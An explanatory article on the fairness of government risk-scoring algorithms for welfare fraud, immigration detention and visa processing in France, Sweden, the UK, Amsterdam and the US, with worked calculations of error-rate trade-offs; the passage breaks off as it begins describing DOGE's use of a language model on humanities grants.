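CNAF, the French family benefits fund, has scored households since the early 2010s to decide which files to check. In 2023 La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the code for older versions of the scoring system. Low income, unemployment, receiving the minimum-income benefit, and receiving a disability allowance while working all raised the score.

Poor families rely more on benefits that require frequent income declarations, and these leave more room for error than a flat payment per child. Even a model that predicted overpayments perfectly would therefore lead to more inspections of poor families. CNAF defends the score on the grounds that it helps find overpayments, most of them honest mistakes, before they grow into large debts, and early correction does help families. In October 2024 fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty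 International, challenged the scoring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They argued that it was discriminatory and broke data protection law, and asked the court to end it.

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a model to flag claims for the benefit paid to parents caring for a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed about 6,000 cases from 2017 and published the results in 2024. The agency had chosen roughly 1,000 of these cases at random, so the reporters could compare the model's selections with how often each group actually made errors. The model disproportionately flagged women, people of foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree, and it was also more likely to flag them wrongly.

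A Swedish government inspectorate had already concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally. Försäkringskassan disputed the analysis. It also said the system was lawful and refused to release details that might help people cheat.

### The UK: a gap by nationality without a nationality input

People who apply for Universal Credit can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) may have received 100,000 fraudulent requests, worth at least £98 million, in the first 18 months after it put applications online, according to *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026). In 2021 the DWP introduced a model that scores these requests. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the model's developers trained it on historical claimant data and fraud referrals.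 The model may therefore have learned from earlier suspicions as well as proven fraud.

An employee reviews each high-scoring request and decides whether to pay. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's own fairness assessment for 2024–25, employees do not see the score and also receive some low-scoring requests, to discourage them from assuming that every case is suspect. The assessment compares groups by how often the model flagged their requests and how often staff then refused the flagged requests. DWP counts a refusal as a correct flag. A figure of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

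| Group | Comparison group | How often the model flagged them | How often the flags were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People over 65 made only 0.1% of the requests and qualify for Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances, which makes the figure of 49 less alarming. The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are more concerning. The model flagged them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and the flags on the older group were much less likely to be correct.

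The flags were about as accurate for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, but many more innocent non-UK nationals had to go through a review. The assessment gives only relative figures, so suppose the model flags 20 of every 1,000 requests from UK nationals and 30% of those flags are correct. Six requests are then refused and 14 people are wrongly flagged. Among 1,000 requests from non-UK nationals, the model would flag about 45 requests, 13 correctly and 32 wrongly.

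DWP considers it a good sign when both measures are on the same side of 1, so it rated the results for couples "good". This test does not account for the size of the differences. With the same assumed rates for single claimants, the model would flag about 17 of every 1,000 requests from couples, and only one of those flags would be correct. Couples would face slightly more wrongful flags than single people, about 15 compared with 14, even though the model flagged them less often overall.

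The department saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination but decided to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. It argues that a higher rate of flags does not mean a group is less honest, because fraudsters lie about their circumstances and can submit requests that resemble those of genuine claimants in that group. It also points out that the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection. People who were flagged and then cleared by staff typically received their money one day later than people who were not flagged. That is much less harsh than DUO's house visits and fines, but the one-day figure leaves out anyone whom staff wrongly refused.

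The benefits look modest too. Trendall reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. That is at most about £710 per refusal. DWP attributes a much larger fall in fraud to its improved controls as a whole. DWP has not disclosed what the model cost.

Nationality does not appear to be an input to the model. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, investigated after hearing concerns about discrimination. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA says it was assured, on the basis of classified information from DWP, that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor. It found no increased risk of disadvantage for EU citizens and took no further action. DWP had already published a gap of 2.27 to 1, but that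 figure covers all non-UK nationals together, so the IMA's finding could be right for EU citizens. Given that gap, though, the absence of nationality as an input does not settle whether the model treats nationalities alike.

DWP could not test the model for bias by race, sex or disability because fewer than 70% of the people it flagged had answered the optional equality questions, and the department requires at least that share. Amnesty International warned MPs, in a submission quoted by Trendall, that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The missing answers make testing harder but not impossible. The Dutch auditors used totals from the national statistics office, and Elzayn and colleagues estimated race from names and addresses. Both methods require an agency to share data with outsiders or do the matching itself.

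DWP has also piloted models for other kinds of error, including undeclared partners, self-employment, savings and housing costs. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, which obtained internal documents, reports that the department's own analyses found disparities in several pilots. Outsiders have struggled to check such findings. In an earlier analysis of the advances model, described in Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the affected age groups were blacked out. Officials said this would stop people from gaming the system. Preventing gaming is a plausible reason to hide a model's inputs, but knowing that a model wrongly flags people in their fifties, for example, would be of little use to a fraudster.

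MPs learned of the live test for Universal Credit reviews in November 2026. IBTimes UK reports that researchers fear the model could disadvantage some claimants. Its mistakes could be more serious than those of the advances model, because these reviews concern people's regular income. The reviews also count towards a target of £14.6 billion in gross savings by 2031, according to the department's October answer to an MP, published by the UK Parliament. The MP had also asked how often models referred people with each protected characteristic, and how many of those referrals proved correct. The department denied that its models refer claims directly and gave no figures for any group.

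## Can careful design make fraud detection fair?

Amsterdam's experience shows more about what careful design can achieve than the failures of Rotterdam and the French fund CNAF, which never tested their risk scores for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. From 2019 to 2023 the city developed Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, and followed most of the standard advice on ethical AI. It gave journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing its case data, so city officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned the totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

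### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model, called Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people and find more errors. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

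The designers of Smart Check chose an "explainable boosting machine", which learns a separate curve for each input. An applicant's score is the sum of the values on those curves, converted to a number between 0 and 1, so an official can see how much each input added. Smart Check had 15 inputs, such as assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcode. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department, where one employee checked the flag and another investigated. A third employee, from the department that pays the benefit, made the decision.

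The training label was the weakest part of the design. The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether staff had considered a case "investigation-worthy", a judgement the city admitted was subjective. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas the manual process flagged only about 7% of people.

The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, criticised it. In response, the designers dropped some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to end the experiment. The council considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

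The council's distrust was probably typical of people on benefits. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK, who had to choose between a slow human decision and a faster AI decision with a higher risk of wrongful refusal. Benefit recipients rejected the AI more often than non-recipients, who overestimated how much recipients would trust it. Officials who rely on their own sense of what claimants will accept may therefore misjudge them.

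### Four measures of fairness

To test Smart Check for bias, the city needed a measurable definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports worked out four such measures for the first version of the model. A flag counts as wrong here if staff saw no need to investigate the applicant.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share (wrong flags as a share of all applicants) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
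| False positive rate (share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate (share of flags that were wrong) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth. A critic could call the model biased against non-Dutch applicants, but a defender could reply that the model's flags on them were more likely to be correct.

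Part of the explanation is that the two groups had different base rates, which can be worked out from the table. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applicants with nothing to investigate. This is 13.70/25.86, or 53%, for Dutch applicants and 17.68/43.88, or 40%, for the others. The base rates were therefore about 47% and 60%. These are the shares of test cases that staff thought worth investigating, so they are far above the rate of fraud and may reflect the staff's bias.

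The model correctly flagged 20.88% of Dutch applicants (34.58% flagged in total minus 13.70% flagged wrongly). Since 47.0% were worth investigating, it caught 44.4% of those cases. This share, called the true positive rate (TPR), was 59.2% for non-Dutch applicants.

A simple identity connects these numbers. Let *p* be a group's base rate, FPR the false positive rate and FDR the false discovery rate. Wrong flags make up (1 − *p*) × FPR of all applicants in the group, and correct flags make up *p* × TPR. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is also FDR/(1 − FDR). Setting the two ratios equal and solving for FPR gives

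FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × TPR.

Smart Check's figures fit it for both groups:

| | *p*/(1 − *p*) | FDR/(1 − FDR) | TPR | Product (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.888 | 0.656 | 0.444 | 0.259 |
| Non-Dutch | 1.482 | 0.500 | 0.592 | 0.439 |

Even if the designers had given both groups the same false discovery rate and the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would still have been 1.482/0.888 = 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants, purely because the groups' base rates differed.

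The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2017 and concluded that if two groups have different base rates, a system cannot give them equal false positive rates, equal false discovery rates and equal true positive rates, unless it never flags a correct case or never catches a wrong one. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result for risk scores in 2016. They showed that a score cannot correspond to the same probability of a wrong case in both groups and also have the same average in both groups, both among people with wrong cases and among people with correct ones, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

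Lighthouse Reports goes further and concludes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The theorem does not say this, and Smart Check's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had cancelled a random quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch, before | Non-Dutch, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 39.8% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.3% |
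| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 32.9% |
| True positive rate | 44.4% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Four of the gaps shrink or vanish, and the fifth stays the same. However, the model misses more cases worth investigating, and officials treat people differently because of their nationality, which may itself be unlawful. The theorem rules out complete equality on all the measures, but designers can still do a lot to reduce the gaps.

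Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The choice was reasonable, but it meant that innocent non-Dutch applicants could still be more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch applicants. Only people with nothing to investigate can be wrongly flagged, and they made up a smaller part of the non-Dutch group. If the model had wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, an innocent Dutch applicant would have had a 26% chance of being flagged and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 34% chance. This chance is the false positive rate, which is the more relevant measure for innocent applicants, while the false discovery rate is more useful to an official deciding how far to trust a flag.

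### Reweighting and the pilot

In May 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff re-examined the cases it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. On the city's chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

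The designers tried to correct the bias by nationality with reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Suppose a training set has 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and staff flagged 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western applicants as worth investigating. If each flagged Western case counts as 1.25 cases and each flagged non-Western case as 0.83, both groups have the equivalent of 50 flagged cases. The designers swap these weights for the unflagged cases, which then also come to 50 in each group. The reweighted data gives the software much less basis for treating inputs that are common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

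On the test data, this nearly closed the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in writing that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Testing every such combination soon becomes impossible because the groups get too small to measure.

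In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the public Algorithm Register of government algorithms, the city describes the model as better than staff at selecting applications to investigate, and as treating groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still listed these advantages when the city last changed it in September 2025, two years after the pilot had contradicted them.

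In that pilot, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. It led to more investigations than the manual process, and its flags were about as likely to be right as caseworkers' flags. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of what happened in the first test.

The extra flags probably arose because the software learned from data in which about half the cases were worth investigating, so its scores were too high for ordinary applications. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If the true base rate was 7% instead of 50%, multiplying those odds by 0.07/0.93 gives 0.096 to 1, or a probability of about 9%. The designers could have solved this by raising the threshold to about 0.94, so that the software flagged only applications with a real probability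 of at least 56%. These figures assume that the manual process found the true base rate, which is doubtful, but the scores were clearly too high.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of applicants overall. A difference of 22% would then mean 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. A model that treated the sexes equally would produce a gap at least that large by chance in nearly one pilot in five.

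The new applicants may also have differed from the old ones. Reweighting corrects a model for the people in the training data, and the correction may be too strong or too weak for later applicants. Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of problem in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, using data from Bristol City Council. They trained models to predict crime rates in the city's wards and measured whether the predictions were less accurate for certain wards, such as those with many Chinese residents. They then applied four standard corrections, including reweighting, and counted a correction as effective if it reduced the gap in accuracy by more than 25%.

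When the models learned from 2016–2021 data and predicted 2022, only 3 of 64 combinations of correction, model and population group passed. When the researchers mixed all the years at random, 6 passed. Some corrections backfired. With one type of model, reweighting widened the gap for wards with many Chinese residents from about 14 to 20 crimes per 1,000 people. The researchers partly blame changes over time, such as the pandemic and new rules on free school meals. The study covers only one city, and predicting crime in a ward is a different task from screening a person's application. But it supports the practice of testing a correction on later data than the data used to make it.

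In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted to test for about another 12 months, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam's methods were good at revealing unfairness but much less effective at removing it. The city found the problem within months and gave up a projected saving because of it, whereas Australia's government defended Robodebt for years.

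### Do caseworkers do better?

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who were also biased. Unusually, the city had measured their errors before introducing Smart Check, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Smart Check's first version had the opposite biases, but in the pilot the reweighted version wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, as the caseworkers had.

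Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that stopping the model therefore also meant choosing a biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the manual process discriminated and said the council had always thought so. The council thought the city should have worked on other problems instead, such as the paperwork that benefits require and officials' distrust of recipients.

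One reason to hold software to a higher standard than caseworkers is that a model applies the same error to everyone. A prejudiced caseworker affects only the applicants they handle, and a colleague may have the opposite prejudice. But a model's uniformity also makes it easier to audit, because testers can rerun it on old cases.

Comparing the caseworkers' bias with the model's is also difficult because officials decide what counts as an error. In Amsterdam, a flag counted as wrong if staff saw no need for an investigation. If those staff were too suspicious of women, some wrong flags on women would have counted as right, and the measured bias would have been too small for both the caseworkers and the model.

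Evidence from other areas of government is mixed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scores reports of possible child neglect and staff decide which to investigate. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated would have been 20% if staff had followed the model alone, but was 9% under their actual decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and other colleagues compared a model with New York judges who decided which defendants to jail before trial. In their simulations, the model could jail up to 42% fewer people without any increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities.

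Designers can also reduce a disparity by changing what a model predicts, as Elzayn and colleagues did for American tax audits. These findings make it hard to argue that either people or models are fairer in general. An agency has to measure the fairness of both on its own cases, and Amsterdam was one of the few that did.

### The case for random checks

Careful testing would not satisfy everyone who objects to risk scores. After the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch parliament asked for a state commission on discrimination, the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme. The commission's *Principes voor profilering* (May 2026) argues for random or full checks. It calls on the government to stop current and planned uses of data-driven profiling, which means using shared characteristics in data to select people for checks.

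The commission argues that agencies have had rules and guidelines for years and have not followed them. Its most recent example is OxRec, a model that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. In February 2026 government inspectors reported that the software contained errors, relied partly on outdated figures and used inputs that could act as proxies for a migration background. The probation service had received warnings in 2020 about possible discrimination but took no concrete action. It stopped using the model after the inspectors' report.

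The commission doubts that technical corrections can solve the problem. It cites research from Eindhoven University of Technology, which concluded that quantitative fairness measures alone can neither establish nor remedy discrimination. A court cannot determine from an error rate whether a difference in treatment is necessary.

It also argues that small differences in how often agencies check people can add up for those who have to deal with several agencies. Suppose five agencies each check 5% of ordinary families and 10% of families with some supposed risk factor, and that the selections are independent. The chance of at least one check is 23% for an ordinary family and 41% for a family with the risk factor. Each agency may consider its own difference of five percentage points proportionate, but the combined difference is 18 points. Under the current guidelines, each agency assesses only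 its own system, so nobody assesses the combined effect.

Random selection gives everyone the same chance of a check, whatever their nationality, so the false positive rate and the true positive rate are equal across groups by design. But it can't also equalise the false discovery rate, which is the share of checks that find nothing to investigate. With Smart Check's base rates, that share would be 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. Few people would call random selection unfair for that reason, which suggests that equal false discovery rates matter less than the other two measures when the purpose is to share out a burden.

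A model trained on random checks would not learn from past investigators' choices of whom to check, but it would still learn from their judgements about the cases.

Checking everyone is even-handed, but it can be harsh. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every welfare applicant at home. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, said Smart Check was meant to limit checks to people who needed them. Checking everyone is easier to defend if the check is an automatic comparison with payroll records and a mismatch leads to a question rather than a suspended payment.

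### The case for targeted checks

Agencies target their checks because they cannot check everyone. In a letter defending risk profiles, the Dutch government argued that capacity for checks is scarce and that profiles make checks more efficient.

A model can find the same number of wrong claims with far fewer checks than random selection. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, 2% of which are wrong, a model flagged 11,400 claims, of which 1,600 were wrong and 9,800 were correct. Checking 11,400 claims at random would find only 228 wrong claims and would subject 11,172 people with correct claims to a check. To find 1,600 wrong claims at random, the agency would have to check 80,000 claims, 78,400 of them correct. If the checks are intrusive, random selection can therefore do more total harm to innocent people, even though it spreads the harm evenly.

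This argument depends on how good the model is, and Smart Check was not very good. In the published test figures, 67% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants were right, compared with 60% for a random choice among the same applicants. For Dutch applicants, the figures were 60% and 47%. If the same error rates held among ordinary applications, and only 7% of those were worth investigating, about 9% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants and 11% of those on Dutch applicants would be right, compared with 7% at random. That is a modest gain in return for the risk of discrimination. The case is stronger for the UK's model for advance payments, which is about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud.

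The commission says that agencies often have no evidence that profiling works better than the alternatives. Sennay Ghebreab co-chaired the group behind the report, and Amsterdam had consulted his research lab on Smart Check. He went further in an interview with the University of Amsterdam, saying that scientific research shows random sampling is at least as effective as profiling. That can't be true everywhere, since some models clearly find more errors per check.

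Profiling could weaken deterrence, which is a different goal from detection, because some people learn that they are unlikely to be checked. If DUO looks mainly at vocational students, a university student who secretly lives with her parents has less to fear. The commission notes that profiling could in theory reduce compliance in this way. Whether it does depends on how people respond, and an agency could find out by randomly choosing which regions use a profile and comparing the total amount of misuse afterwards.

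An agency can also combine targeting with random selection. It could reserve some checks for a random sample, which would show what the model misses and whether it still does better than chance. Or it could give every group a share of the checks, instead of working down a single ranking. Moon and Guha compared a single ranking with group shares for housing, using data on homeless families and single adults in a large North American city. If only 5% of people could get housing and families came first, refugees would be 26% more likely to receive it than non-refugees, because more of them were in families. Giving families 70% of the places and single adults 30% would halve that difference to 13%. The equivalent for fraud checks would be to limit how heavily any one group is checked, though the agency would then find fewer errors.

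Moon and Guha add that a lottery may be hard to justify when some people have much greater needs than others. This objection is weaker for fraud checks, because nobody needs to be investigated. It applies more to models used to offer help. De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam build one to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The commission is cautious even about supportive uses, because an agency may later use the data to punish people.

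If the government keeps profiling, the commission wants a central supervisor to test each system for discriminatory effects in advance and to track how often different agencies check the same groups. A draft Dutch technical standard, released for consultation in March 2026, would require an independent audit and a real-world trial before an agency uses a profiling algorithm. Smart Check's trial exposed the problems that earlier tests had missed.

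In September, three months after the commission published its final report, a Senate committee asked the commission's former members what had happened to their recommendations. The vice-chair, Mirko Noordegraaf, replied that agencies do change their policies and procedures after taking the commission's "discrimination test", and that the test should be more obligatory (Eerste Kamer, *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme*, 2026). The government had apparently not responded to the report by mid-October, when the Ministerie van BZK's *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (2026) discussed plans for its response.

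## What happens when officials write their preferences into a tool?

Amsterdam's designers tried to keep prejudice out of Smart Check, but in the four cases below, officials deliberately wrote their preferences into a tool. They did this by editing a table of points, keeping a list of nationalities or typing instructions to a language model. Court cases, information requests and leaks have since exposed many of those instructions. But proving that an instruction caused harm requires showing that it changed the tool's output and that the output changed what officials did. Officials who already meant to detain almost everyone, or to cancel almost every grant, might have done so without software.

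### Immigration detention without a release option

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people it wants to deport and decides whether to hold them while their cases are pending. The law requires it to detain some of them. For the rest, officers are supposed to consider whether the person is dangerous or likely to flee. Since 2012 a program called the Risk Classification Assessment has given them recommendations. An officer enters facts about the person, and the program adds up points for flight risk and for public safety. It rates each total low, medium or high and looks up the combination in a table. The table originally had four possible results: release, detention with the option of release on bond (a cash deposit), detention without bond, and leaving the decision to a supervisor. Supervisors could override any recommendation.

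Evans and Koulish published the scoring rules in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) after a freedom-of-information dispute that lasted years. They had also asked for the evidence behind the points, but ICE supplied none.

By February 2013 supervisors were overriding a quarter of the recommendations. For example, many refused bond to people with a drink-driving charge although the program had recommended it. ICE changed the program's scoring rather than ask supervisors to follow its recommendations more closely. In January 2014 headquarters told field offices that the new scoring would match "the actual Detain/Release decisions" of its staff more closely, so supervisors would need fewer overrides.

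For example, someone with two minor traffic offences in the past five years scored 4 points (2 + 2) for public safety. ICE lowered the top of the low-risk band from 4 to 3, so the same person became a medium risk. Evans and Koulish found that ICE had based such changes on supervisors' past decisions, not on evidence that people with these records had committed crimes after release. Like a model trained on investigators' past suspicions, the new scoring could reproduce the staff's mistakes.

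Some of the changes made the tool more lenient. The 2014 version gave more weight to family ties and a settled address, and a year later ICE stopped counting most traffic offences.

The flight-risk score changed most in February 2015. President Obama had announced new priorities for deportation, which included people who had entered the country illegally since the start of 2014. ICE built that date into the score, adding 14 points for anyone who had entered after it. Community ties, such as a citizen spouse or a long-standing address, could take off at most 6 points. That left 8 points, the top of the medium band, so these ties alone could not make a recent arrival a low flight risk. ICE also stopped counting whether a person had absconded before.

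Evans and Koulish argue that the US constitution allows this kind of detention only to prevent flight or danger. A government can reasonably decide to deport recent arrivals first, but that priority doesn't make them more likely to run away. Evans and Koulish also found that the program rated drink-driving as severely as the gravest crimes when deciding whether to detain someone, but much less severely when deciding how secure a facility the person needed. The designers therefore seem to have known that the first score exaggerated the danger.

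In the same revision, ICE removed the option of recommending bond. On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, it also removed the option of recommending release, so the program could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. An ICE spokesman, quoted in ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, confirmed the 2017 change but stressed that officers always made the final decision.

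In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared those officers' decisions shortly before and shortly after the change. The share of people released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. The people ICE arrested in early June 2017 were presumably much like those it had arrested in late May, so the new software probably caused the drop.

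Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the program's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Afterwards, the program recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, and officers overrode that recommendation only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release someone against the program's advice.

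Few studies of government software isolate an effect this clearly, but the method can't separate changes that happened at the same time. Hausman notes that ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and that he could not tell how much of the effect came from changes to the flight-risk scores. If managers privately told officers to release fewer people that week, the estimate would include the effect of that instruction too.

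The New York office's figures suggest that its managers had their own policy. The figures come from *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), which Hausman wrote for a lawsuit. "Low-risk" here means that the program rated the person low on both scores.

| Year | All cases: released or offered bond | Low-risk cases: released or offered bond | Low-risk cases: program recommended release |
|---|---|---|---|
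| 2013 | 40% | 56% | 37% |
| 2014 | 40% | 65% | 71% |
| 2015 | 8% | 24% | 64% |
| 2016 | 6% | 42% | 73% |
| 2017 | 3% | 15% | 61% |
| 2018 | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| 2019 (to September) | 2% | 4% | 0% |

The biggest overall fall came in 2015, two years before ICE removed the release option. The loss of the bond recommendation can explain some of this, but not the fall among low-risk people, because the program had never recommended bond for them. The program still recommended release for 64% of them that year, and officers often ignored the recommendation. The office also handled only half as many cases as in 2014, so it may have been arresting a different mix of people.

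The software explains even less of what happened in 2018. The program recommended detention for only 19 of the 163 low-risk people and left the other 144 to a supervisor, yet the office detained 158 of the 163. Removing the release option meant that officers could detain people without overruling a recommendation to release them, but officials still chose detention in nearly every case.

The New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders sued in February 2020. Their clients included a delivery worker from Peru who lived in New York with his wife and daughters. ICE had arrested him on 18 February, after local police charged him with petty theft, and he had until 9 April to work with a lawyer on a request for bond. The plaintiffs said immigration judges eventually granted bond to about 40% of the people whose requests they heard.

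ICE denied having a "no-release policy". A senior official said that officers considered every case individually, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or a pending charge. The judge replied in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Hellerstein, 2020) that ICE had not shown a sudden rise in that share around 2017, so the share could not explain the fall in releases. He found that a no-release policy very probably existed, and ordered the office not to apply stricter standards than it had used before 6 June 2017. He did not try to separate the software's effect from the managers'.

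The government appealed but withdrew the appeal that October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. In a settlement announced in March 2022, ICE promised to decide each case individually. Three years later the plaintiffs went back to court, and Hellerstein ruled that the office had not changed its practices in any measurable way. Newsday reports that the office had released 0.8% of people since the settlement and set bond for another 0.4%. Most of that period was under President Biden, so the practice outlasted the administration that had removed the release option. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, ICE must now agree on a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers, and each day of non-compliance extends the court's monitoring by a day.

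### Suspect nationalities in UK visa processing

From 2015 the UK Home Office sorted visa applications with a "streaming tool", which rated each one green, amber or red, based partly on nationality. The Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities it considered risky, and applicants with those nationalities were more likely to get a red rating. Officials examined red applications more closely, took longer over them and refused them much more often. The government's inspector of borders and immigration warned that the ratings might in effect be deciding the applications.

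The list was not automatically illegal, because British equality law allows ministers to authorise different treatment by nationality in immigration decisions. The Home Office relied on this power.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a legal campaign group. They argued that the system was self-reinforcing. Refusals counted as evidence against a nationality, which helped to keep it on the list and led to more red ratings and more refusals.

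Suppose 10% of visa applicants from each of two countries, A and B, do not qualify, and only country A is on the list. Officials give country B's applications an ordinary check, catching 60% of unqualified applicants and wrongly refusing 2% of qualified ones. They look harder at country A's applications and give less benefit of the doubt, so they catch 90% of unqualified applicants but wrongly refuse 10% of qualified ones.

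| | Country A (on the list) | Country B (not on the list) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 10% × 90% = 9% | 10% × 60% = 6% |
| Wrong refusals | 90% × 10% = 9% | 90% × 2% = 1.8% |
| Refusal rate | 18% | 7.8% |

Anyone who updates the list from refusal rates will conclude that country A's applicants are more than twice as risky, although the two groups are identical. The gap doesn't have to grow from year to year, but country A will stay on the list even if it was added because of a bad year or an official's hunch. The Home Office could have tested for this by having officials decide a random sample of applications without seeing the ratings.

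In August 2020, before a court could rule, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool. It said it would redesign the process and consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality. In the meantime, it would sort applications by personal details such as previous travel, but not by nationality. It did not accept the charity's allegations and said it was reviewing the tool to make its processes more streamlined and secure. It has since built another tool, which prioritises immigration cases for its staff.

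The evidence that the list affected the ratings is strong, because the ratings were designed to use it. The evidence that the ratings affected decisions is weaker. A red application could be more likely to fail because of its rating or because of real problems in the file, and refusal rates alone can't separate the two. The case ended without a trial, so nobody had to measure how much of the difference in refusal rates the loop had created.

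### One prompt and 1,400 humanities grants

ICE's designers had to edit a scoring table to change their program, but someone using a language model can change its behaviour by typing a sentence. A few words in that sentence can define the label, set the threshold and choose the inputs.

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants related to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), a term for efforts to include disadvantaged groups. The endowment's staff rated their current grants' connection to DEI and similar subjects as high, medium, low or none ("N/A"). Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new White House body set up to cut spending, then took over. Neither had experience in government or in awarding grants.

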